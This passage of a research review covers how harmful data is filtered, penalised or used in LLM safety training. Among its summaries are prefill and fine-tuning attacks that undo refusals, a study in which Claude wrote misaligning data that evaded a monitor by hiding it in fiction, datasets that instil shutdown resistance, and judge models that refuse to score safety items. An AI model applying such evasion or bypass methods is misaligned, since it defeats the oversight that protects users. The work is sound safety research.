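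Yang and colleagues also used the probe to reduce toxicity without changing any weights. They slightly adjusted the activations of just over half the neurons, using the probe to choose the direction of each change. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, though the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the originals less closely. A developer could therefore train a probe on flagged responses without ever training the language model on them. Such a probe should work better if toxic pretraining gives a model a clearer representation of toxicity, as Li and colleagues argue.

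### Refusals in the first few tokens

Refusing a harmful request is a different behaviour from avoiding toxic words, and a model can learn it largely by changing how it starts its reply. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering the probabilities of only the first few tokens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found signs of this shortcut in Llama-2 and Gemma chat models. When given harmful answers, the chat models made predictions that differed from those of their base models mostly at the first few tokens.

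Even the base models looked safe when their replies began with a refusal. Starting each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama-2 base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for the Gemma base model. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama-2 chat model produced harmful content 42% of the time.

Fine-tuning can undo this kind of safety quickly. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the Llama-2 chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. In a separate test, Qi and colleagues strongly limited how much fine-tuning could change the first five tokens of each answer. The rate then rose to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. This is better evidence than the comparison of predictions because it shows that protecting those positions preserves refusals.

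Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, use the gradient to explain why the effect is concentrated in the early tokens. SFT pushes a token up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Once a reply has begun with a refusal, the base model already finds the rest fairly predictable, so the push is weaker. Their proof assumes that the later tokens have probabilities close to 1, but the average they measured was closer to 0.5. That leaves the push at about half strength, so predictability can explain only part of the concentration. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) similarly attributes the effect to a training signal that weakens later in the response. An unlikelihood loss has the opposite bias and pushes hardest on predictable tokens, the ones Pei and colleagues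 warn about.

### Using harmful answers to teach recovery

Qi and colleagues also used harmful answers in training without penalising them or teaching the model to imitate them. They fine-tuned the Llama-2 chat model on 256 harmful requests and on ordinary instructions, which were included to preserve its general behaviour. Half the time, they put up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. The loss covered only the refusal, so the harmful text served as context, like a masked prompt.

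| Harmful tokens supplied | Harmful answers before training | Harmful answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The model's win rate on general requests fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still make it answer requests it had been trained to refuse. A developer who had deleted every flagged answer could not have built these examples, because they use the beginnings of harmful answers.

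DPO can also make harmful text less likely beyond the opening of an answer if the rejected responses are harmful. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, removed the refusals from three models with 8 or 9 billion weights and retrained them on pairs of safe and harmful answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of a harmful answer, ordinary DPO reduced the log-probability by an average of 3.3 per token, which makes a token about 27 times less likely.

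A staged version of DPO increased the average reduction to 9.0, or a factor of about 8,100. It started with pairs where the model's own answer was already close to the safe one, moved on to harder pairs, and replaced the reference model between stages. Replacing the reference model resets DPO's gap to zero and its gradient weight to 0.5, so some of the extra reduction may come from larger gradient updates rather than from the order of the examples. Supplying a harmful opening still worked 15% to 29% of the time, compared with 34% to 60% after ordinary DPO.

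### Recognising harm and refusing it

A model may stop refusing while still recognising harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signs of harmfulness in a model's internal activity grow stronger as a harmful reply continues. These signs are hard to detect at the words the model has just written, but become clear when researchers insert the markers that normally open the assistant's turn.

Later fine-tuning seems to further separate a model's internal representation of harmfulness from its refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that in all 138 fine-tuned text models it tested, harmfulness could still be read from the model's activity at the request, even as refusals weakened. But a model doesn't necessarily use a signal that can be read from its activity. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that finding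 localised parts linked to refusal doesn't prove that safety as a whole is just a filter on an otherwise unchanged model.

The wording of a refusal may affect how long the refusal behavior lasts. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) argues that models learn stock refusals much as they learn any fixed sentence. At the output layer, the gradient's size was 58.6 for a stock refusal, 54.4 for an unrelated fixed sentence, and 7.3 for a natural response that addressed the particular request.

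Models trained on the natural responses gave fewer harmful answers than those trained on blunt refusals, both before and after further fine-tuning. Much of the final advantage existed before the further fine-tuning, and the evidence that their safety lasted better is mixed. For Mistral-7B, further fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers from 10.5% to 70.1% with natural responses and from 23.9% to 86.5% with blunt refusals, which is nearly the same increase. For Qwen2.5-7B, the increase was slightly larger with natural responses.

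Refusals can also depend on too few neurons. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) report that disabling a few thousand neurons in some chat models removes most safety behaviour. They ran preference training while gradually switching those neurons off, which forced the rest of the network to take over. Afterwards, disabling three times as many neurons had little effect. This complicates Yang and colleagues' view that thinly spread changes make safety fragile, because spreading the behaviour more widely protected it here. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not test whether the behaviour also survives harmful fine-tuning.

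### Comparing a penalty with removal

These studies locate the changes that training makes, but they can't show whether deleting the harmful examples would have worked better. Testing that would require training a second copy of each model on the same data without the harmful responses, which Lee, Yang, Kumar and their colleagues did not do. Finding toxic neurons after DPO is not evidence for deleting preference pairs either, because the neurons came from pretraining and would remain after the deletion too.

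*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) makes a closer comparison, but of knowledge rather than conduct. Using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens, and pretrained models on the remaining text. For some models, they also applied a reversed-SFT step to the most medical of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary steps.

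They then measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers each model needed to predict them as well as an unfiltered model. Among models with about a billion weights, the one that was only filtered needed 0.10 million tokens, while the one also trained with the penalty needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. Adding the penalty barely affected performance on general text but reduced performance on biology somewhat more than filtering alone. Even the larger figure is only 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining, so a determined attacker could still restore the knowledge. In a smaller model, the penalty also helped without filtering, but the two worked better together.

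One of Glarou and Jaggi's tests suggests that how unlikely the unwanted text has become is a poor measure of how deep the change goes. Optimisers keep running averages of past gradients, and Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate averages for ordinary training and for the penalty. When they used shared averages in a model with 113 million weights, the loss on medical papers rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47. But the model was no harder to retrain, because nearly all the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps. The much larger reductions that Kumar and colleagues measured could be similarly short-lived, since they didn't test whether the reductions survived further fine-tuning.

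O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that little research had examined how a model that never learned something differs internally from one trained to suppress it. Glarou and Jaggi likewise do not establish whether their penalised models contain less medical knowledge or only store it in a form that fine-tuning takes longer to recover.

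## Errors of harm classifiers and what they cost

Deletion and penalties both act on whatever a classifier flags, so its mistakes affect both. A *false positive* is a harmless response that the classifier flags, and a *false negative* is a harmful one that it misses. How often each occurs depends on both the classifier and how much harmful text the data contains.

### How rare harm makes most flags wrong

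Suppose a developer uses a classifier to screen 100,000 logged responses, 1% of which are harmful. The classifier flags 90% of the harmful responses (its *recall*) and 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flagged responses are harmful, so the *precision* is 15.4%. In general,

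precision = (harmful share × recall) / (harmful share × recall + harmless share × false-positive rate)

If half of the responses were harmful, as they might be in a set of answers to hostile prompts, the same classifier would flag 45,000 harmful and 2,500 harmless ones, a precision of 94.7%. Precision reaches 50% when about 5.3% of the responses are harmful. Even when precision is high, many harmful responses can still go unflagged. The classifier misses 5,000 when half of the responses are harmful, which is 9.5% of the unflagged responses, compared with 100, or 0.1%, when 1% are harmful.

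Test scores can hide this effect. Developers usually report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (not the word-overlap F1 used for chatbots). The imaginary classifier has an F1 of 92.3% when half the responses are harmful and 26.3% when 1% are. *Shieldstral* (2026), which describes a classifier with 3 billion weights, reports an average F1 of 84.9% on text safety benchmarks and 91.3% on a more detailed test with balanced classes. These are strong results for such a small model, but a developer can't use them to work out what share of its flags in an ordinary chat log would be right.

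### What a wrong flag costs under each treatment

In the first example, deletion removes 4,950 harmless responses, or 5% of the harmless text, which may matter little to a developer with plenty of data. If the developer penalises every flagged response instead, 85% of the penalised responses are acceptable answers. Pairing each flagged response with a refusal is no better, since the model then trains on 5.5 unnecessary refusals for every warranted one. Under all three treatments, the 100 missed responses stay in the fine-tuning data, where the model is trained to imitate them.

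How much damage the wrong penalties do depends on where they fall. Suppose a certain phrase is the right continuation in some context, and the classifier wrongly flags a fraction f of the responses that contain it. The developer applies the ordinary loss to the unflagged responses and an unlikelihood loss of equal weight to the flagged ones. If p is the probability of the phrase, the average loss is

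−(1 − f) × log p − f × log(1 − p)

The training loss is lowest when the probability p equals 1 − f, where f is the share of responses the classifier wrongly flags. If it wrongly flags 5% of them, training aims for a probability of 0.95, only slightly below 1. If it wrongly flags 60%, the target falls to 0.40. Deleting the flagged responses would keep the target at 1 in both cases, provided some examples remain.

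With reversed SFT, by contrast, the two terms partly cancel, leaving −(1 − 2f) × log p, so training drives the probability towards 1 if f is below one half and towards 0 if it is above. The calculation considers one phrase in isolation, ignoring weights shared with other text, but it shows why an overall false-positive rate is a poor guide to the damage. A 5% rate does little damage if the errors are spread evenly over all harmless text, but the same number of errors concentrated on one way of speaking could teach the model to avoid it.

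In Korbak and colleagues' pretraining experiment, the very low threshold for toxicity may have had this effect on some quite ordinary phrases.

### Dialect and identity

Classifier errors tend to be concentrated in particular kinds of text. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, traced one such bias from annotators to classifiers. Models trained on the hate-speech datasets they studied were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if the tweets were in African-American English or were written by people who identified themselves as African American. Some of the bias came from annotators who didn't take the dialect into account. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them it was in African-American English.

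Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested whether the bias carries over to a language model. They applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 medium, using online comments labeled for toxicity.

| Method | What it does | Use of toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Fine-tunes the model on non-toxic comments | Removes it |
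| PPLM | Adjusts the model's internal activity as it writes | Trains a separate classifier on it |
| GeDi | Combines the model's probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on non-toxic text | Does not train the main model on it |
| Output filtering | Writes ten continuations and returns the least toxic | Trains a separate classifier on it |

The first method removed toxic examples, and the other three steered or selected the output. None of them penalised toxic examples in the language model's own training.

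All three methods that change the model's predictions made it worse at predicting harmless tweets, especially those in African-American English or with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in what Xu and colleagues call White-aligned English, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Stronger detoxification widened the gap. GPT-2's perplexity on African-American English was about three times its perplexity on White-aligned English before GeDi was applied, and almost 400 times at GeDi's strongest tested setting.

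Crowdworkers saw the same pattern in generated text when they compared the detoxified models' continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect with those of the original GPT-2. All the detoxified versions tended to change the subject when the prompt was in African-American English. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) also found that detoxified models handled minority dialects and identity terms worse. Both studies used filtering and steering to detoxify the models, not penalties.

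These results count against removal based on biased labels, but they don't support a penalty based on the same labels. By the earlier calculation, a penalty should do more damage to any group whose speech the classifier often flags, though neither study tested this.

Removing comments with disputed labels didn't eliminate the bias either. Xu and colleagues had already dropped every comment that 10% to 50% of annotators called toxic. The bias remained because annotators can agree on a wrong label, and because many truly toxic comments are about minorities, so a classifier learns to associate the names of those groups with abuse.

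### Current filters and guardrails

Newer classifiers show similar patterns. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four filters for pretraining text and three guardrail models, which are classifiers that screen a deployed model's prompts and answers. They tested all seven on sentences from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. The table shows the share of sentences that each of four of these systems flagged, by the gender terms in the sentence.

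| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words used to filter the C4 corpus | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

Differences between regions were even larger. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences with Central American mentions and 6.5% of those with Western European mentions. A list of slurs showed the opposite pattern for gender, flagging sentences with transgender terms slightly less often (3.5% against 5.7%), because it contains no slurs specific to transgender people.

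The percentages are high partly because the comparison covers only sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so they aren't rates for ordinary web text. The comparison also doesn't establish that the flagged sentences were harmless. Web pages that mention women, transgender people or some nationalities may be pornographic more often than other pages, which would account for some of the difference. The agreement between the guardrails and the list of sexual words makes this plausible, but the guardrails could also agree with the list because they react to the words themselves.

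To find actual errors, Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decide whether to remove each one, considering the harm of both keeping and losing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of the text the filters flagged and 91.3% of the text the guardrails flagged. A toxicity classifier flagged one sentence that described how doctors scrape a wart to examine it.

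These figures don't measure false-positive rates, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed and asked about removal instead of harm. They also gave the guardrails single web sentences as if a user had typed them, although developers build guardrails for conversations. The students agreed on only 85% of their decisions. For example, in advertisements for sex work, the annotators' notes supported removing 41 sentences for treating sex workers as commodities, and keeping 22 others, some very similar, because deletion would make sex workers invisible.

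### Harm that a classifier misses

The same audit gives some idea of what simple filters let through. Of the 257,210 sentences that passed every filter, each guardrail classified between 3,921 and 10,800 as unsafe (1.5% to 4.2%). More than two thirds of those Llama Guard flagged concerned privacy or intellectual property, which none of the filters covers. MD-Judge mostly flagged sentences for toxicity or the portrayal of groups. It flagged 2,948 on those grounds, although three of the filters target hateful or toxic language. Since the guardrails are often wrong too, these counts don't measure how much harm the filters missed.

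Word lists miss threats and insults that contain no listed word. A classifier that sees only the response can't detect harm that depends on who is asking, as with the password-reset instructions. *Shieldstral* notes that text suited to a cybersecurity research tool could be dangerous on a mental-health platform, but most classifiers give it the same label in both places. Its own classifier therefore takes a written question along with the text, such as whether the text encourages violence.

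A correct label can also be a poor guide to how an example affects training. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which 45% of its answers to unrelated test questions were misaligned. They then estimated each example's *influence*. An example is influential if training on it moves the weights in a direction that makes misaligned answers more likely. For comparison, they also ranked the examples by their scores from WildGuard, a classifier for harmful prompts and responses. They tested several ways of choosing a fifth of the examples to remove, and trained 12 models for each.

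| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
| The 20% with the most influence | About 40% |
| The 20% with the least influence | Almost 55% |
| The 20% that WildGuard scored most harmful | No significant change |
| The 20% that WildGuard scored least harmful | About 47% |

WildGuard correctly labelled all of these examples harmful. When Paulo and colleagues mixed bad advice with an equal amount of good advice, WildGuard scored a randomly chosen bad example above a randomly chosen good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.71% for the influence estimate. So although the influence estimate better predicts how much damage a piece of bad advice will do, it is worse at detecting bad advice.

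The researchers computed influence scores from answers to the same questions they used in testing, although using only half the questions gave similar results. An example's influence also depends on the model, so scores from one model worked less well for filtering another's data. Even the best choice of examples to remove lowered misalignment by only five points. Training on a random 5% of the bad advice, or about 295 examples, reproduced the full effect. A classifier with 95% recall would miss about that many, although ordinary data in the same mixture might hide the effect.

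### When no single example looks harmful

Some training data causes harm that nobody would find by reading the examples one at a time. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, had Claude write fine-tuning examples meant to misalign a small test model without alerting a monitor like the company's own. Claude could practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The researchers deliberately made the test one-sided, and the monitor is only one of several defences. The result shows that such data exists but does not show that it is common in ordinary logs.

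In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for datasets that look like normal fine-tuning data but give a model an unrelated behaviour, such as recommending self-harm or resisting shutdown. They collected 6,575, most of about 150 examples. Machine-learning researchers who read 64 of the datasets predicted a behaviour correctly in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%, and a leading language model did so in 86%. Because the search favoured surprising datasets, these figures probably understate how well people would do on ordinary data. Ye and colleagues also cite an accidental case, in which Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset of business skills and later found that it had made the model more dishonest.

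Deleting the visibly harmful parts may not help in such cases. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) examined synthetic records of AI agents using tools, made by a generator that was told to include harmful actions. Models fine-tuned on the records became misaligned even when the researchers had filtered out those actions. The paper suggests that the tendency is spread through the rest of the record, perhaps in the choice of tools or the order of calls, but doesn't establish which.

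One response is to predict the effect of the data as a whole. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), a language model dropped problematic examples more accurately when it was also given a forecast of how the data would change a model. The researchers tried this on UltraChat, a public dataset that had already passed OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data. Filtering with forecasts led to the least added misalignment in all four models tested, though a plain classifier did equally well in one. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) instead uses gradients to look for harmless-looking examples that weaken safety. The possible sources it identifies include failed tool calls and very direct answers.

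### Penalising text by its influence

If influence predicts damage better than a harm score does, a developer could use it to decide what to penalise. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) did this for toxicity. It estimated the influence of every token in a billion-token web corpus on toxic output, subtracted the token's influence on harmless output so that common words would drop out, and used the result to choose at most 2% of the tokens. Models were then trained from scratch with reversed SFT on those tokens and the ordinary loss on the rest. The table shows results for a model with 160 million weights. Toxicity is the score of the most toxic of 25 continuations for each prompt, averaged over prompts.

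| Treatment | Toxicity | Perplexity on web text | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.557 | 25.8 | 45.0% |
| Deletion by word list | 0.413 | 25.6 | 43.3% |
| Deletion by toxicity classifier | 0.339 | 25.6 | 44.0% |
| DPO | 0.348 | 26.5 | 47.4% |
| Penalty on influential tokens | 0.101 | 26.8 | 43.3% |

The penalty reduced toxicity far more than deletion did, but it also slightly reduced general ability. Reversed SFT on whole responses has ruined other models, so choosing the tokens carefully and training normally on the remaining 98% probably matter a lot.

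The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the methods also chose different text. Coalson and colleagues separately tried deleting the most influential documents, using a simpler influence score. Deleting half the corpus reduced toxicity by a third and raised perplexity by 21%. This suggests the penalty contributed something that deletion couldn't, but the simpler score may also have picked the wrong documents. The influence estimates and the main test also used different prompts from the same benchmark, which may have favoured the method.

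### When a language model is the judge

A language model used as a judge can make mistakes a small classifier can't, such as refusing to answer. Menezes and colleagues used Claude to score the Manacá models on a set of test conversations that included six safety items. Claude refused to score two of the six, regardless of the tested model's reply. The software that delivers Claude's answers reports such a refusal as a normal completed request, so no error appeared. The scoring program averaged only the four scored items, and eight earlier reports from the project had the same gap before anyone noticed.

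When a judge model refuses to score a response, the sample shrinks in a test, but the effect could be worse in a filter for training data. If the filter treats a missing score as "not flagged", harmful answers to the most sensitive prompts stay in the data for the model to imitate. If it treats a missing score as a flag, it penalises good refusals of those prompts. A developer should therefore count the judge's refusals separately and send those cases to another judge or a person.

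Simple rules for spotting refusals fail too. In the same project, a rule-based check flagged the final model's responses to 6 of 218 harmful requests as failures to refuse. When the researchers read the six responses, they found that four were refusals in unexpected words and only one was a real failure. The check's precision was one in six, close to that of the imaginary classifier, and it was low for the same reason, which is that the model hardly ever complied. Using the six as rejected responses in DPO would have penalised mostly good behaviour.

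Menezes and colleagues list other weaknesses that researchers have found in safety judges. Changing the style of a response can change the verdict, and different judges often disagree. Judges also rate refusals on ethical grounds more favourably than people do, which could push a model towards refusing too much if the judge also picks the chosen responses. In one study they cite, rewording a single judge model's instructions changed the measured rate of harmful responses to 400 harmful requests by up to 24.2 percentage points. A developer comparing deletion with a penalty would need to keep the instructions fixed, since a difference that large could hide the effect of either treatment.

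### What flipped labels do to DPO

In preference data, a wrong flag can reverse a pair, so that training favours the harmful answer or penalises the acceptable one. DPO weights such pairs heavily. If 10% of the pairs are reversed at random and the model has learned the right preference from the others, the gradient weights worked out earlier for gaps of 20 and −20 (0.12 and 0.88 at β = 0.1) give the reversed pairs about four fifths as much total weight as the correct ones.

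If the model can't distinguish the reversed pairs from the others, the two pushes balance at a gap of about 22. Random errors therefore limit how far DPO moves the model but don't change the direction. If more than half the pairs of some recognisable kind are reversed, DPO moves the model in the wrong direction on that kind of pair. A large model can also memorise individual reversed pairs, which this calculation leaves out.

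*Label smoothing* builds some doubt into the loss. The developer picks a small number ε and trains on both orders of each pair:

loss = −(1 − ε) × log σ(β × gap) − ε × log σ(−β × gap)

Unlike the ordinary DPO loss, this one is lowest at a finite gap, where σ(β × gap) equals 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, training stops widening the gap at about 22. This limits how firmly the model can learn any one wrong label, but it limits correct labels equally.

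Another approach assumes that someone knows how often labels flip. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) cite work by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan that makes this assumption. If ε is the flip rate, the standard correction is

loss = [−(1 − ε) × log σ(β × gap) + ε × log σ(−β × gap)] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random flips, this loss equals the DPO loss on the true labels. Its second term has the opposite sign from the one in label smoothing. With ε at 0.1, the gradient weight therefore never falls below 0.125, so training keeps widening the gap on every pair, including the reversed ones. The errors cancel only across many similar pairs. The correction also needs the right flip rate, and a classifier that flags one dialect twice as often as another doesn't have a single rate.

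Kim and colleagues argue that flip rates are rarely known, and treat each pair's label as uncertain instead. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimate q of the probability that one response is better than the other. It then trains against the least favourable probability within a certain distance of q:

worst-case probability = q ± √[ρ × q × (1 − q)]

The developer sets ρ, which controls how much to distrust the estimates. The adjustment always goes against the model's current preference, and the result stays between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.1, a confident estimate of 0.90 becomes about 0.81 once the model agrees with it, so training continues but stops at a smaller gap. An estimate of 0.60 becomes about 0.45, which pushes the model back toward a gap of zero. For any estimate between about 0.35 and 0.65, the loss is lowest at a gap of zero, so the model learns no preference from a doubtful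 pair.

The researchers tested DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback and on a simulated maternal-health programme in India, where health workers can phone only a few women each week and the model writes the rule for choosing them. It was more robust to noisy preference labels than ordinary DPO and earlier robust versions. Neither test covered harmful responses, where labelling errors are more likely to follow a pattern. If a classifier is 99% sure that a harmless sentence in some dialect is toxic, DPO-PRO will train the model largely as if that label were correct.

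### Deleting doubtful cases and penalising clear ones

A developer can also treat responses differently depending on the classifier's confidence. Suppose the classifier from the first example has a second, stricter threshold that catches 60% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. The two thresholds divide the 100,000 responses into three bands.

| Classifier score | Harmful | Harmless | Treatment |
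|---|---|---|---|
| Above the strict threshold | 600 | 495 | Penalise |
| Between the thresholds | 300 | 4,455 | Delete |
| Below both | 100 | 94,050 | Train normally |

The penalty now falls on 495 harmless responses instead of 4,950, and still covers two thirds of the harmful ones the classifier can find. But the classifier's precision is only 55%. When harm is this rare, even a strict threshold may not justify a penalty without a further check.

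An obvious way to check the flagged examples is to run a second classifier on them. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it will confirm 810 of the 900 harmful examples and only about 248 of the 4,950 harmless ones, raising precision from 15% to 77%. If it instead repeats half of the first classifier's false positives, precision rises only to 25%. Stranisci and colleagues' audit suggests that independent mistakes are unlikely. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, which come from different organisations, agreed well beyond chance (0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and both flagged sentences about women and transgender people more often. Llama Guard agreed much less with either, at 0.34 and 0.30, but it also flagged sentences about these groups more often.

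*Shieldstral* uses a second model to clean its own training data, dropping every example whose label the second model disputes. Doing this with flagged responses would remove many random errors, but also some hard cases near the boundary between harmful and harmless, which are often the examples a model most needs in training. A person could decide those cases instead, if there are few enough.

Comparing automatic judges can't reveal errors they share, so someone has to check flags by hand, separately for each dialect or group in the data. A random sample of 200 flags from a group estimates the classifier's precision for that group to within about seven percentage points, which is enough to find the groups where most flags are wrong before a penalty affects them.

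## What published safety datasets and training recipes contain

Many developers take preference pairs from public datasets instead of flagging responses themselves. The labels in these datasets can be wrong, as any classifier's or annotator's can. Even a correct label may not show whether a response is safe, because an annotator can mark one response as safer than another while considering both unsafe.

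### An audit of two popular datasets

Before running their DPO experiments, Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify every response in the public data they planned to use as safe or unsafe. The data consisted of 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University, and 49,388 single-turn pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The classification followed a policy on dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment.

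The judge classified 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF as safe. Only 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs (11.8%) had a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. The researchers trained on those pairs and published them as a new dataset.

Their percentages are enough to work out how often each combination occurred.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
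|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

In PKU-SafeRLHF, only about one pair in 300 ranks an unsafe response above a safe one. Most pairs contain two unsafe responses, one of which annotators considered less harmful. Kumar and colleagues' description of the dataset's safety labels as effectively inverted is therefore too strong.

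### How "safer" turns into "safe"

In a comparison, the annotator must pick one response even when both are bad or both are fine. DPO software then labels one response "chosen" and the other "rejected", whatever quality the annotator was comparing.

In one PKU-SafeRLHF pair, a user asks how to hide a licence plate to steal fuel. Neither response refuses. The chosen one gives a muddled tip about where to hide the plate, and the rejected one only asks whether anything would really help. In an HH-RLHF pair, a user asks for a politician's home address. The rejected response politely declines, while the chosen one says "sure" and asks what the question is. Neither gives the address, but training on this pair with DPO would penalise the refusal.

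*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety label for each response in addition to the comparison between responses. A developer who loads only the comparisons discards those labels.

For the HH-RLHF dataset, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers compared some responses for helpfulness and others for harm. The dataset has only about 45,000 harm comparisons, many of them from longer conversations, so the 49,388 single-turn pairs must include many helpfulness comparisons. In those, the rejected response is probably just less helpful, such as a worse bread recipe.

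In PKU-SafeRLHF, 97.9% of rejected responses are harmful, compared with 12.8% in HH-RLHF. An unlikelihood loss on every rejected response would therefore penalize mostly harmful text in PKU-SafeRLHF but mostly acceptable text in HH-RLHF. If a developer deleted the rejected responses from PKU-SafeRLHF and ran SFT on the rest, more than four-fifths of the responses the model learned to imitate would still be harmful.

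A pair in which both responses are unsafe can still teach a reward model that some answers are worse than others, and the reward model never has to generate either one. DPO on the same pair trains the generating model to favour a harmful answer over a worse one, with no refusal to learn from. Duan and colleagues discarded human-preferred responses for this reason, and the audit suggests how common the problem can be.

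### How far to trust the audit

GPT-4o-mini did all the judging. Kumar and colleagues compared its labels with their own on 200 responses and found 93% agreement. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-4o-mini had labeled a harmful response safe. The 200 responses came from safety tests of the researchers' models, not from the two datasets, so the judge's accuracy on the datasets is unknown.

Of the 100 test responses that the judge labeled safe, 13 were harmful. If 13% of its "safe" labels on the datasets were also wrong, about 76% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF would be safe, not 87%, and about 1,400 chosen responses in the cleaned dataset would be harmful. The finding about PKU-SafeRLHF would hardly change, because only one of the judge's 100 "unsafe" labels was wrong. Three other judge models matched the human labels 82% to 91% of the time, so using a different judge would probably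 have produced a somewhat different set of pairs.

The researchers didn't train a model on the unfiltered pairs, so they can't say how much the cleaning helped. The nearest comparison uses BeaverTails, a related dataset in which people had labelled each response as safe or unsafe. The researchers built 45,175 pairs from it, about four times as many as in the cleaned dataset. The table shows the average share of harmful responses on three safety benchmarks after ordinary DPO. Each result comes from one training run.

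| Model | Cleaned pairs | BeaverTails pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 23.6% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.9% | 58.5% |

The smaller dataset worked much better, and Kumar and colleagues suspect the BeaverTails pairs are noisier. But those pairs cover only 4,617 prompts, so less variety could also explain part of the gap.

In an earlier audit of HH-RLHF, *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) reviewed the dataset by hand and with automatic tools, tested its effect on models' safety, and examined the 100 most influential papers that cite it. They found problems with the quality of the data and with its definition of harmlessness, and concluded that these can make a model's safety behaviour differ between demographic groups. Keeping only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one wouldn't fix a poor definition of harm.

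### Harmful responses made on purpose

Some developers generate their own rejected responses, which gives them more control over what the label means. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report from the chip company NVIDIA, describes two kinds of safety pair, both generated with five open models.

In preference pairs for harmful prompts, the chosen response is safe and the rejected one is unsafe. The developers obtain unsafe responses by putting the request inside a jailbreak template, or by asking directly and keeping the outputs that a safety classifier flags. In pairs for harmless prompts, the chosen response is a normal answer and the rejected one is a needless refusal. They produce the refusals with a template containing an instruction to refuse. The harmless-prompt pairs penalise excessive caution, which a dataset of only harmful prompts can't do.

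NVIDIA uses these pairs to train a 235-billion-parameter reward model rather than to train the released Nemotron model directly. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores 16 of Nemotron's responses to each prompt. It has learned from the stored harmful text which responses to score low, and it applies those low scores to what Nemotron generates at that point in training.

The same developers use a safety classifier to filter responses to safety prompts in their SFT data. They also found that some of the models that generated their training data occasionally promoted nationalistic narratives, so they deleted every example containing phrases such as "our values". The phrase filter probably deleted some harmless examples too.

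### Pairs built from the model's own responses

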